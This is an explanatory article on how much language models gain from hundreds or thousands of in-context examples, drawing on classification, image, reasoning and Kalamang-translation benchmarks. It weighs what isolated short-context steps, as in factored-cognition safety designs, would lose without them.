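# Many-shot in-context learning and what isolated short-context steps lose without it

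## What is many-shot in-context learning, and what is an isolated step?

Many-shot in-context learning teaches a language model a new task, without retraining it, by placing hundreds or thousands of worked examples in the prompt. The model reads the examples and then a new case, which it answers by following the same pattern. The method became practical around 2024, when developers released models that could read several hundred thousand words at once. Users have since applied it to sorting messages, summarising articles and translating a language from a grammar book placed in the prompt.

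An isolated step is one call to a model that receives only a short text chosen for it, not the rest of the larger task. Some AI safety researchers would like to build capable systems out of many such steps, because people can inspect short steps one by one. But a few pages of text cannot hold ten thousand examples. How serious that loss is depends on what a model learns from those examples, and on how much of it search, written notes or further training can recover.

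### Tokens, windows and examples

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, which can be single characters or whole words. Google's developer page *Understand and count tokens* gives about four characters per token and 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens, so a token is roughly three quarters of a word. The context window is the most tokens a model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. *Long context*, Google Cloud's guide to its Gemini models, compares the window to a person's short-term memory. The comparison fits in that the model loses whatever it picked up from the window when the call ends, and the next call starts without it unless someone puts the text back in.

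Suppose a bank wants a model to sort customer messages by what the customer needs. Researchers often use a public dataset for this, Banking-77, in which each message carries one of 77 labels. A very small prompt might hold the following rows, with labels from the dataset and invented messages:

| Customer message | Label |
| --- | --- |
| I tried to add £50 this morning and the app refused it. | top up failed |
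| My wallet had gone by the time I got off the bus. | lost or stolen card |
| Adding money from my other account keeps giving an error. | top up failed |
| I haven't seen my card since Saturday. | |

The first three rows are examples, also called shots or demonstrations, each pairing an input with its correct output. The model has to fill the empty cell. In-context learning means doing a new task from material in the prompt, like this, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Three examples show the format and two of the labels. More examples can show the other 75 labels and how the people who labelled the data distinguished similar kinds of complaint.

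In fine-tuning, an engineer trains the model further on the same rows, which changes its weights, so the prompt afterwards needs only the new message. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods. Fine-tuning takes more computation at the start but less per query, whereas in-context learning requires the model to process a long prompt every time. An operator can reduce that computation by caching, which means processing the examples once and reusing the result, but only if every query uses the same examples. Fine-tuning is not available for some models. OpenAI's page for its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists it as unsupported, so outside customers can teach that model only through what they put in its context window.

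### How many examples fit

Bertsch and colleagues found that Banking-77 examples average 27.4 tokens each, including the message, label and formatting. A window of W tokens therefore holds about W / 27.4 examples, minus a few to leave room for instructions, the new message and the answer. According to Google Cloud, most generative models of a few years ago were limited to 8,000 tokens, which is enough for about 290 examples, or fewer than four per label. The full training set of 10,003 examples takes about 274,000 tokens.

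| Tokens available | Banking-77 examples that fit | Average per label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | about 290 | under 4 |
| 32,000 | about 1,170 | 15 |
| 128,000 | about 4,670 | 61 |
| 256,000 | about 9,340 | 121 |
| 922,000 | all 10,003, with some 650,000 tokens to spare | 130 |

The last row is Astra's. OpenAI lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives 1 million tokens for all four current Claude models. Several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have smaller windows. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists 256,000 tokens for Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B, a window that holds about 660 fewer examples than the full set.

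These counts depend on how a model splits text into tokens. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) uses GPT-4o's tokenizer and reports 13.13 tokens per Banking-77 example, less than half the figure above. It also reports that 5,386 examples fit into a 128,000-token window, or about 24 tokens each, so the 13.13 figure probably leaves out the formatting. On either count, the whole training set fits easily into a current frontier model's context window.

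Longer examples fill the window much faster. In one of the datasets that Bertsch and colleagues used, a dialogue with its summary averages 167.9 tokens, so the old 8,000-token window would hold 47 of them. Zou and colleagues give averages of up to 408 tokens for mathematics problems with their solutions. At 408 tokens each, only 19 would fit.

Researchers call in-context learning "many-shot" when the prompt contains hundreds or thousands of examples, though no exact threshold separates it from the older few-shot practice. The term comes from a 2024 paper by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*. According to Zou and colleagues, the paper went beyond classification and found that more examples generally helped, but it studied only one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google Cloud, promoting its own product, now calls the method "one of the most unique capabilities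 unlocked by long context models" and advises developers to start by putting everything into the context window. At OpenAI's list price for Astra, $10 per million input tokens, a 250,000-token prompt costs $2.50 per query, or about 25 cents once the examples are cached. Both rates double above 272,000 input tokens.

### Factored cognition

The idea of isolated steps is older than long context windows. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, described it in a May 2018 talk as factored cognition, which means splitting a large problem into many small subproblems and giving each to a worker with little context. The workers were people, and Ought planned to have machine learning imitate them later.

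Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project's web page, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. It starts with the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes with a computer, then lets that person delegate up to 100 tasks during that time to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes by its own clock, but its answers arrive immediately. Every copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on. The second level has 10,000 workers, each of whom works for no more than 15 minutes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls this repeated step "amplification".

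In the design Ought described, each worker gets a workspace with one question. The worker can answer it, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask subquestions, which go to other people in fresh workspaces. Information passes between workspaces only through questions and answers. Because every worker is new to the problem and soon leaves, the system has "no unobserved latent state that is accumulated over time", meaning that nobody in it has built up an understanding of the task beyond what is in the record.

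That property attracts safety researchers. When developers train a system only on its results, they cannot see what its reasoning is aimed at. In a factored system, people can read every step, and a bad outcome would have to come from a chain of steps, each of which people had endorsed. Ought considered this far from a guarantee but a much better starting point.

A model call fits the worker's role well because it starts from the same weights every time, and everything specific to the task has to be in its context window. Whoever chooses what goes in the window therefore decides how isolated the call is. The model still has what it learned in training, much as a human worker has their schooling, but it carries over nothing learned on this particular task.

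Ought recognized this difficulty early, in a talk that listed cases that looked especially hard for factored cognition. Among them were problems for which people would normally learn concepts over an extended period, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. By that point, a reader has built up concepts and rules of thumb by solving many simpler exercises. A worker with 15 minutes lacks that preparation, so the system needs some explicit substitute for it, and the speaker was unsure how to provide one. A tree of workspaces can in principle run any algorithm, but it is unclear whether people can come up with the right one by putting together short tasks. A prompt with ten thousand examples serves a model much as the first half of the textbook serves the reader.

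### Four ways to keep the context short

In the bank example, the archive holds 10,003 labelled messages, and there is one new message to sort. A full-context reasoner is a single model call with the whole archive in its context window. Designers who want to avoid such a call have four main alternatives.

- (a) The step sees only its subquestion. It gets the new message, perhaps with the list of 77 labels, and has to rely on what the model knew beforehand.
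- (b) The step gets passages that another step chose. The usual form is retrieval: a program ranks the archive by likeness to the new message, and the prompt contains, say, the top 50 entries. BM25, one of the rankers that Bertsch and colleagues tried, works from the words that two texts share. The answering step never learns what the ranker passed over.
- (c) The step searches a store itself. Belcak and colleagues stored long documents as files outside the prompt and gave the model ordinary command-line tools for reading parts of them. The model opens a passage, reads it, and decides what to open next.
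- (d) A chain of steps passes on a bounded note. In one set-up of Belcak and colleagues, the model works until its conversation reaches a threshold, for instance 12,000 tokens, and then writes a compact account of where things stand. A fresh conversation starts from the original task and that account alone. In a more extreme version the model does this after every single action. At the bank, each step would read a batch of the archive, revise the note and hand it on.

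Short and isolated are different properties. A context is short if it has few tokens, whereas isolation depends on where the text comes from and what it can carry. Belcak and colleagues, whose motive is efficiency, not safety, call a context short at roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens and long from about 256,000. They measured three open-weight models and found that generating a token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. A 50,000-token prompt can fit about 1,800 Banking-77 examples, so a short context can be many-shot when the examples are small. Even a one-sentence prompt is not isolated if the sentence was written in the previous step to pass on that step's plans.

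Arrangement (a) is strictly isolated. The answering step in (b) is also isolated, but whoever does the choosing gains influence over the answer. The searching step in (c) has a short context, but it directs its own reading, and what it has read accumulates across searches. The chain in (d) has a memory, but the memory is in ordinary language, so a person can read it, unlike the internal state of a neural network.

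Real designs mix these. In Ought's proposal, messages could contain pointers, which are references to large objects that a worker could open as needed. This moves the design from a pure form of (a) some way towards (c). Without pointers, a worker could not say why the protagonist of a given novel crashed the car, because the novel does not fit into the question.

Of the four arrangements, (a) can recover what a full-context reasoner learns from many examples only if the model already knew the task. Retrieval (b) and search (c) should do well if the few archive entries most similar to a new message contain everything relevant to it, but badly if that information is spread across thousands of entries, because no selection of 50 would contain it. A chain of notes (d) can in principle cover the whole archive, but it has to compress it. A note of 2,000 tokens leaves 26 tokens per label, slightly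 less than one average example, so (d) can work only if the archive can be reduced to rules of about that length.

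## How much do models gain from hundreds or thousands of examples?

The first broad measurements, from 2024, used models that developers have since replaced. The gains were large for classifying short texts or images, and small or erratic on most other tasks. Newer work found that some models now also benefit from dozens of worked solutions to mathematics problems. The size of the gain matters because an isolated step can lose only what the model would have learned from the long prompt.

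### Sorting texts into many categories

Bertsch and colleagues tested models with about 7 billion weights on five classification datasets. Besides Banking-77, they used TREC, which sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, a version of TREC with finer labels, and NLU and Clinic-150, which consist largely of requests to digital assistants. They also used a sixth dataset, SAMSum, which pairs chat dialogues with summaries. Their main model was a variant of Meta's open-weight Llama-2 that other researchers had trained further to read 80,000 tokens. They shuffled each training set ten times, put the first examples of each shuffle in the prompt, and averaged the accuracy on 250 test items. They restricted the model's output to valid labels.

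With 1,000 examples, this model's accuracy was on average 36.8 percentage points higher than with 10, and the largest gain was 50.8 points. But ten examples are a low baseline. They can show at most ten of the 77 labels in Banking-77, so much of the gain probably comes from showing the model each label at least once. The original Llama-2 is a stronger baseline, since its 4,000-token window already holds 100 to 162 examples. The table gives each model's best accuracy in per cent.

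| Dataset | Labels | Llama-2, 4,000 tokens | Llama-2, 80,000 tokens | Examples at which the 80,000-token model levels off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC | 6 | 82.3 | 90.0 | 75 |
| TREC, finer labels | 50 | 61.4 | 77.2 | 500 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 87.5 | 500 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 88.1 | 750 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 89.3 | 1,000 |

"Levels off" here means the smallest number of examples tested at which the model reached 95% of its best accuracy. Datasets with more labels need more examples to reach this point, roughly 7 to 13 per label. The number of labels doesn't fully explain how many examples are needed, though. When Bertsch and colleagues removed half the labels from Banking-77 and Clinic-150, the model needed fewer examples, but when they did the same to datasets with fewer labels, it sometimes needed more.

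At the average lengths in the two datasets, 750 Banking-77 examples take about 20,600 tokens and 1,000 Clinic-150 examples take about 22,300. Belcak and colleagues would still call such a context short. A step given 20,000 tokens of randomly chosen Banking-77 examples, and no other context from the task, would come within four or five points of the best this model could do with its whole window. For this kind of task, isolation hurts performance much only if the designer limits the step's context to a page or two.

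Summarization improved much less. On SAMSum, scores rose until at least 250 examples, but the long-window model's best BERTScore was 81.2, compared with 79.8 for the original Llama-2. BERTScore measures how closely a summary matches a reference in meaning.

The same study also tested two of the strongest models of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on Clinic-150 with 50 to 3,000 examples. Their accuracy rose at first but levelled off early. The models could write any label in these runs, and part of the rise came from their inventing fewer. The number of invented labels kept falling after accuracy stopped improving. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that returns on fairly simple tasks may diminish before 1,000 examples, though they ran each setting only once, so small differences mean little. Diminishing returns make sense if a stronger model already has a good idea of what a label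 like "meal suggestion" covers and needs the examples mainly to learn the list of labels.

### Sorting images

Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 14 image datasets, with up to almost 2,000 examples in the prompt. The tasks included recognising skin diseases, land use in satellite photographs, and animals in trail camera images. On the ten classification datasets, each model's best score was on average 17 points above its score without examples. This somewhat overstates the gain, because the best number of examples was chosen using the test scores themselves.

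The gains varied a lot between datasets. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, Gemini went from 36.2% to 74.2%. On a task that asks whether a drug molecule will bind to its target, it went from 48.0% to 55.5%, where guessing would score 50%. Jiang and colleagues summarise their results as a substantial improvement on every dataset, but their detailed results include exceptions: drug binding for both Gemini and GPT-4o, and a set of eye photographs for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also often did worse with a few examples than with none, and recovered only as the number grew. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, did not benefit from the examples.

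For Gemini, accuracy on most datasets rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of examples. Jiang and colleagues fitted a line of this form:

accuracy(N) ≈ accuracy(0) + e · log₁₀(N + 1)

Here N is the number of examples and e is the points gained each time N grows tenfold. For the skin-disease images, accuracy(0) was 33.3% and e was 6.94. The line predicts 46.6% with 80 examples and 53.5% with all 805, so the first tenth of the examples gives about two thirds of the predicted gain. On this task, a step with a tenth of the context would score about seven points lower than one with the full context.

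It is unclear whether open-weight models have caught up on images. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests newer ones, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, but with no more than 32 examples.

### Tasks other than classification

Zou and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a wider range of tasks, lengthening the prompt in steps from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Classification improved steadily with more examples. Most models also got better at summarising news articles, but the gains shrank as the prompt grew. Translation improved little, and results on science questions and symbolic puzzles rose for some models and fell for others. In mathematics, more examples helped only strong models, and only when the examples included step-by-step solutions.

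ManyICLBench divides 16 tasks into two groups. Similar-sample tasks need only the few examples closest to the query. This group consists of four classification datasets and a puzzle about naming shapes. In all-sample tasks, the closest examples matter no more than the others. This group includes the mathematics problems, the news summaries, and puzzles such as putting words in alphabetical order. The table shows the average scores of three large models.

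| Model | Type of task | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | similar-sample | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| | all-sample | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral-Large | similar-sample | 49.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
| | all-sample | 61.5 | 60.9 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2-72B | similar-sample | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| | all-sample | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |

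On the similar-sample tasks, Llama and Qwen roughly doubled their scores between 1,000 and 64,000 tokens. On the all-sample tasks, neither rose more than about three points above its starting score, and Mistral-Large never exceeded its starting score. The 2024 models thus gained least from a long prompt on tasks that draw on the whole set of examples, which complicates the case against isolated steps because those are the tasks where isolated steps would be expected to lose most.

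This may be because there was little to learn from the examples on these tasks, for instance if a model either can or can't do the algebra, or because there was plenty to learn but the models couldn't take it in. Zou and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They compared prompts full of different examples with prompts that repeated the same ones, and found that on some all-sample tasks the additional different examples made no significant difference. That result fits the first explanation just as well. Stronger models would gain from long prompts only if the second is right.

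### What happens when the prompt gets very long

The drops in the last column of the table are far larger than any of the all-sample gains. Llama-3.1-70B's score on the all-sample tasks dropped from 54.4 at 64,000 tokens to 18.6 at 128,000. Zou and colleagues found that it often got stuck repeating the same lines of reasoning. In one problem, it had to work out how many pairs can be picked from nine things. It correctly got 36 with shorter prompts but got 42 with the longest.

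They suspect that training is the cause, because the long texts Meta used to fine-tune the Llama 3.1 models averaged only about 38,000 tokens. Qwen2-72B supports this explanation, since it is about the same size and held steady at the same length. To save memory, the team ran the largest models with less precise weights, although a check suggested that this did not change the overall trend. They also repeated examples when a dataset had too few to fill the window, so some of the longest prompts contained little new material.

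Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, also repeated examples, but as a deliberate test. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B examples from 18 datasets, repeatedly doubling the number of examples and reusing them once a dataset ran out. They reasoned that repeats should do no harm if a model can handle a long prompt, but performance generally began to decline once the prompt took up more than a quarter of the context window. The decline was steepest in writing one-sentence news summaries and in reasoning tasks such as working out dates.

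A quarter of the window is about 500,000 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro but only 32,000 for Llama 3.1, so this rule does not give one safe prompt length for all models. The test also measures only the harm from added length. In a real archive, the next thousand examples contain new information, which may help more than the added length hurts. This probably helps explain why Bertsch and colleagues, who never repeated examples and stayed within 80,000 tokens, saw no comparable drop. In their classification tests with random examples, accuracy with the fullest prompt was at most 2.3 points below the best.

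More recent work on small models still finds declines. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) tested two models with 7 and 8 billion weights and context windows of about a million tokens. They gave the models increasing amounts of text in Javanese or Sundanese before asking them to translate. Translation quality rose until the examples took up about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, then stayed level, and dropped somewhere in the second half of the window. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, sometimes did about as badly as it had without any examples, or worse, while its answers became abnormally long.

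Salim and colleagues also took their examples from different sources than the test sentences. Most earlier studies draw both from one dataset, which makes the examples more useful than ones people would have to collect themselves. The gains may therefore be smaller in practice, even if length causes no problems.

Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026) report similarly uneven results for Qwen2.5-7B in *AdapShot*. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the model scored 54% with 8 examples, 78% with 256 and 67% with 1,024. Going from 256 to 512 examples lowered its score on one set of mathematics questions from 48% to 23%, but raised it on another, SVAMP, from 15% to 46%. The team used these scores as baselines for a method it was promoting, so it had little reason to make them look good. The scoring also requires an exact match. Without examples the model scored 20%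 on QNLI, where guessing yes or no gives about 50%, so it must often have failed to answer in the required form. Some of the later gain therefore comes from learning how to write the answer.

Prompt length alone can lower accuracy on reasoning tasks. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) tested two ways of lengthening prompts. Accuracy first rose, then fell below that of a plain prompt with no examples. Shortening the prompt by using fewer examples restored accuracy.

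### Does it matter which examples the model sees?

If a few well-chosen examples did as well as thousands, an isolated step would lose very little. Baek and colleagues tested whether choosing examples carefully still beats choosing them at random when there are many of them. They compared random examples with four alternatives: the ones most similar to the query, a set as varied as possible, a set ordered from easy to hard, and only hard ones.

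With 64 examples in the prompt, choosing them carefully made little difference. Three models, 18 datasets and four selection methods give 216 comparisons with random choice, and a careful method was significantly better in 18 of them. At the 95% confidence level, chance alone could produce up to 11 such results. Three other published methods for picking examples did no better.

The proposed explanation is that 64 examples already cover most of what a dataset contains. When each text was mapped to a point in space, with similar texts close together, 64 examples spanned over 80% of the full set's volume in almost every dataset. With fewer examples, choosing the ones most like the query did help.

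Bertsch and colleagues found that examples resembling the query kept a small lead over random ones, of up to five points, even in their longest prompts. Baek and colleagues attributed this to Llama-2's smaller window, which limited the number of examples. That can't be the whole reason, because Bertsch and colleagues used up to 2,000 examples, while Baek and colleagues compared methods at 64. It seems likelier that their much stronger models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, depended less on having a close match in the prompt.

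They also tested the effect of wrong examples by swapping in outputs from other examples. Performance suffered little when up to about a quarter of the examples were wrong. With more wrong examples it fell, most of all in translation into languages such as Bemba and Ewe, for which little training text exists. Baek and colleagues point out that the models are probably less proficient in these languages and so have to rely more on the examples. By the same reasoning, an isolated step should lose most on tasks that were rare in the model's training data.

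Adding examples helped more than choosing them. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 3,000 new examples for each task and rated them. Adding the top-rated half to the original examples raised the model's average score across translation, reasoning and classification from 57.4 to 60.1. Even at the peak, the additional examples filled less than 3% of the context window, though 3% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 2-million-token window is still 60,000 tokens.

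### Worked solutions and newer models

Since 2024, developers have trained models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these reasoning models make better use of examples that show the full solution to a problem. A geometry example can take about 30 times as many tokens as a Banking-77 message with its label, so the researchers used at most 128 examples.

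Models without this training, such as Llama 3.3 70B, improved steadily with more examples in classification, but more worked solutions often made them worse at mathematics. The reasoning models generally improved. Qwen3-14B solved 66.2% of the geometry problems with 16 worked solutions in the prompt and 73.1% with 128, and it wrote about 24% less reasoning per problem. With its reasoning switched off, it solved 65.8% with the same 128 examples.

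They also ran GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI. The table compares its accuracy with that of Qwen3-14B when the examples are in their original order. DetectiveQA contains questions about detective stories.

| Task | Model | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
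| | Qwen3-14B | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| DetectiveQA | GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |

Chung and colleagues describe the Qwen3 models' gains in mathematics as almost continuous, but in these figures Qwen3-14B makes nearly all of its progress in the last step, from 64 to 128 examples. However, they found the same overall trend with a new set of examples in five random orders. GPT-5.2 gained five points on the detective stories, about two in number theory and none in geometry. The figures start at 16 examples, so they leave out whatever the first 16 contributed.

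In one experiment, Chung and colleagues tested whether the models learn methods from the solutions. They kept all the geometry questions and answers but gave every problem the first problem's solution. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference. With 128, it lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.5 points for Qwen3-14B. They take this as direct evidence that the models absorb procedures.

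In the same results, much of the gain doesn't depend on correct procedures. With the wrong solutions, Qwen3-8B still rose from 57.6% to 65.8% between 16 and 128 examples, a gain of 8.2 points compared with 9.4 with the right ones. Qwen3-14B kept about half of its gain. Models also did better with solutions they had written themselves than with the ones in the dataset, even when some of their own had the wrong final answer.

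The order of the examples mattered more as their number grew. In classification it is the other way round. Bertsch and colleagues found that reordering 1,000 examples changed less than half as many predictions as reordering ten. To find a good order for worked solutions, Chung and colleagues turned each one into a point in space, as above, so that a sequence of examples becomes a path. They then added up how sharply the path turns:

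Θ = θ₂ + θ₃ + … + θₙ₋₁

θᵢ is the angle between the move to example i and the move away from it. Across three mathematics tasks, orders with a smaller Θ tended to give higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.55. With 64 examples, a procedure that searches for smooth orders raised GPT-5.2's geometry score from 75.4% to 80.8%. The model's best geometry score, 81.2%, came from 16 examples in a smooth order, and with 128 examples the score fell to 76.0%. Sixteen such examples would fit easily into an isolated step.

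Choosing the examples is harder. Models did worse with the training problems whose questions most resembled the new one than with the original set or even the least similar problems. Two questions about triangles can look alike but need quite different methods. A program that selects examples by similarity, as in arrangement (b), could therefore give the step the wrong ones.

A brief search found no test that gives the leading models of 2026 hundreds or thousands of examples. The closest evidence comes from *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models work on long tasks for up to 12 hours. On 42 of these tasks, *EdgeBench* compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with a 200,000-token window and with a one-million-token window. With the larger window, the model scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Both versions could keep files and progress notes outside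 the context, but these did not make up for the smaller window. The result is only weak evidence about learning from labelled examples, because the window in such tasks fills mostly with the model's own earlier work.

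## Can a model translate a language it knows only from a grammar book?

Training does almost nothing to prepare a model to translate Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. With a Kalamang grammar book in the prompt, the best models of 2024 translated short English sentences into the language and scored about as well on an automatic metric as a person who had studied the same book. Without the book, they could barely translate. However, the evidence comes from about a hundred test sentences, and nobody fluent in Kalamang has checked the results.

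### The language and the materials

Most speakers of Kalamang live on the largest of the Karas Islands, off the coast of West Papua in Indonesia. The linguist Eline Visser published a Kalamang dictionary online in 2020 and a grammar of about 500 pages in 2022. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer, Visser and three colleagues turned this material into a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book, or MTOB. It tests whether a model can translate between Kalamang and English using the grammar, a bilingual word list and a few hundred sentences paired with their translations. Kalamang suits the test because it uses the Latin alphabet and has no close relative among widely spoken languages.

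| Material | Size | Length in words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar book | about 500 pages | 99,600 |
| Word list | 3,813 entries | 9,000 |
| Parallel sentences | about 400 | 4,800 |

These sizes come from *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), in which Aycock, Stap and colleagues reran the benchmark and examined it closely. Their word counts include punctuation. Other researchers give 375 parallel sentences, not 400. The book also contains more than a thousand example sentences, each with a translation.

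According to Aycock and colleagues, the whole book takes up over 200,000 tokens of context. That is about two tokens per word, well above the usual rate for English, probably because models break Kalamang words and grammatical abbreviations into small pieces. Tanzer and colleagues prepared excerpts for models with smaller context windows. According to *Cartridges* (2025), a study of how to store long texts compactly, the longer excerpt has about 100,000 tokens and consists of the chapters Tanzer's team considered most important for translation. *SIEVE* (2026), which trains models on such texts, used a medium-sized version of about 50,000 tokens.

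Three of the book's own examples give an idea of the task:

| Kalamang | Word for word | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bal se sorat koraru | dog, already, fish (object), bite | The dog has bitten the fish. |
| ma sontum lengetat merengguen | he, person, villager (object), gather | He gathered the village people. |
| mu kiem | they, run | They run. |

A careful reader can see that the verb comes last and that the ending *-at* marks the object. The reader can then easily guess that "They have gathered the fish" might be *mu se sorat merengguen*.

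Tanzer and colleagues set aside 50 test sentences in each direction and kept them out of the model's prompt. These sentences also appear in Visser's online dictionary. Together they contain 374 different Kalamang words, and Aycock and colleagues found that 106 of these appear nowhere in the book, the word list or the parallel sentences. Some of the 106 are presumably words from those materials with different endings, and some are borrowings from Indonesian, which large models know well, but a translator has to guess the rest.

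### How chrF scores a translation

MTOB measures quality mainly with chrF, which compares a translation with a single reference translation, character by character. It ignores spaces and looks at every sequence of one to six characters. Precision is the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the translation. The program averages each of them over the six lengths, giving P and R, and combines them in a way that gives recall more weight:

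chrF = 100 · 5PR / (4P + R)

Suppose the Kalamang sentence is *mu kiem* and the reference is "They run". One model writes "They ran" and another writes "They are running".

| Length of sequence | Sequences in the reference | Shared by "They ran" | Shared by "They are running" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 13 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 11 |
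| 5 | 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 9 |

For "They ran", P and R are both 0.493, so chrF is 49.3. For "They are running", P is 0.204 and R is 0.447, so chrF is 36.1. The second translation may well be better, but it shares less spelling with the reference. A score of 50 therefore doesn't mean that half the translation is right, and even a completely wrong translation scores above zero, because any two sentences in the same alphabet share some letters.

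Some results below use two other measures, chrF++ and BLEURT. chrF++, which Aycock and colleagues prefer, also counts shared words and pairs of words, so it takes more account of word order. BLEURT is a trained model that estimates how close a translation is in meaning to the reference. Scores on the three measures are not interchangeable.

### The first models against a human learner

Tanzer himself served as the human baseline. He spent more than ten hours reading the grammar, then worked through the test over several weeks, consulting the parallel sentences and the internet. The 2023 models all did worse than he did, though Anthropic's Claude 2 came closest.

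| Direction | Best model, chrF | Tanzer, chrF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

The whole book did not fit in any of these models' context windows. Claude 2's window held 100,000 tokens, less than half the book's length, and the 8,000-token windows typical at the time would hold about 4% of it. So it was unclear whether the models fell short because they learned poorly from the book or because they were given so little of it.

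Both Tanzer and the models scored higher when translating into Kalamang, the language they didn't know, than into English. This is partly because of how translations are scored. An English reference contains details that the Kalamang sentence leaves open. For instance, Kalamang has no definite article, and *ma* can mean "he" or "she", so a translator who understands the sentence perfectly can still lose points by picking the wrong pronoun.

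### Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the whole book

Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, with a context window large enough to hold all three materials at once. Google's researchers tested it with no book, half the book and the whole book. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, highlighted the result in a post. According to Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* (2024), Google claimed that the model learned to translate from English to Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content". The claim covers only that direction. A sceptic quoted by Slator asked whether only 200 people could judge the translations, and whether they had been consulted.

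According to Aycock and colleagues, Google had the human learner from the original study rate the models' translations along with his own, which they note could bias the results. He was also not fluent in Kalamang. This matters less for translations into English, because a rater can compare two English sentences. For translations into Kalamang, the direction in which Google claimed parity, he could check the wording against the reference but had little basis for deciding whether a different wording was also correct.

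Automatic scores do not depend on a human rater. *MiniMax-01* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, gives such scores for a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. That version scored 16.8 chrF from English to Kalamang with no book, 53.7 with half the book and 57.9 with the full book. Tanzer scored 57.0. Gemini roughly matched him in this direction, but a lead of 0.9 points on 50 sentences is too small to show that it translated better.

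Aycock and colleagues ran Google's smaller and cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash on both sets of test sentences combined. With the book, the word list and the parallel sentences, its score rose from 11.0 to 43.7 chrF++ into Kalamang and from 12.7 to 46.1 into English. The table shows four of the English translations they printed, which the model produced with the whole book but without the word list or the parallel sentences.

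| Without the book | With the whole book | Reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fiber is wet, is it Dian's fault? | The fiber boat is there, which one is Dian's grandfather's? | There are two fibre boats there, which one is Dian's grandfather's? |
| The young man is very strong. | After I planed, I went to cut the keel. | After planing, I use the panggut to chop the keel. |
| You are very kind. | He/She is not sick. | He has a kidney-disease. |
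| The Kalamang people are very strong. | The Kalamang people are fishing for lobsters. | Kalamang's father's family have one hundred coconut leaf stems. |

Without the book, the model writes fluent English that shares almost nothing with the source except names and borrowed words such as "fiber". With the book, it often gets the gist, but it can reverse the meaning, as in the third row, or invent something, as in the fourth. These mistranslations are worded as confidently as the good translations, so a reader who doesn't know Kalamang can't tell them apart.

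### Later models

MiniMax tested six models, including its own. Meta's *Llama 4* page adds two more. The table gives chrF from English to Kalamang.

| Model | No book | Half book | Full book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 54.3 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, later version | 16.8 | 53.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.2 | 49.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen-Long | 16.6 | 48.5 | 45.9 |
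| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
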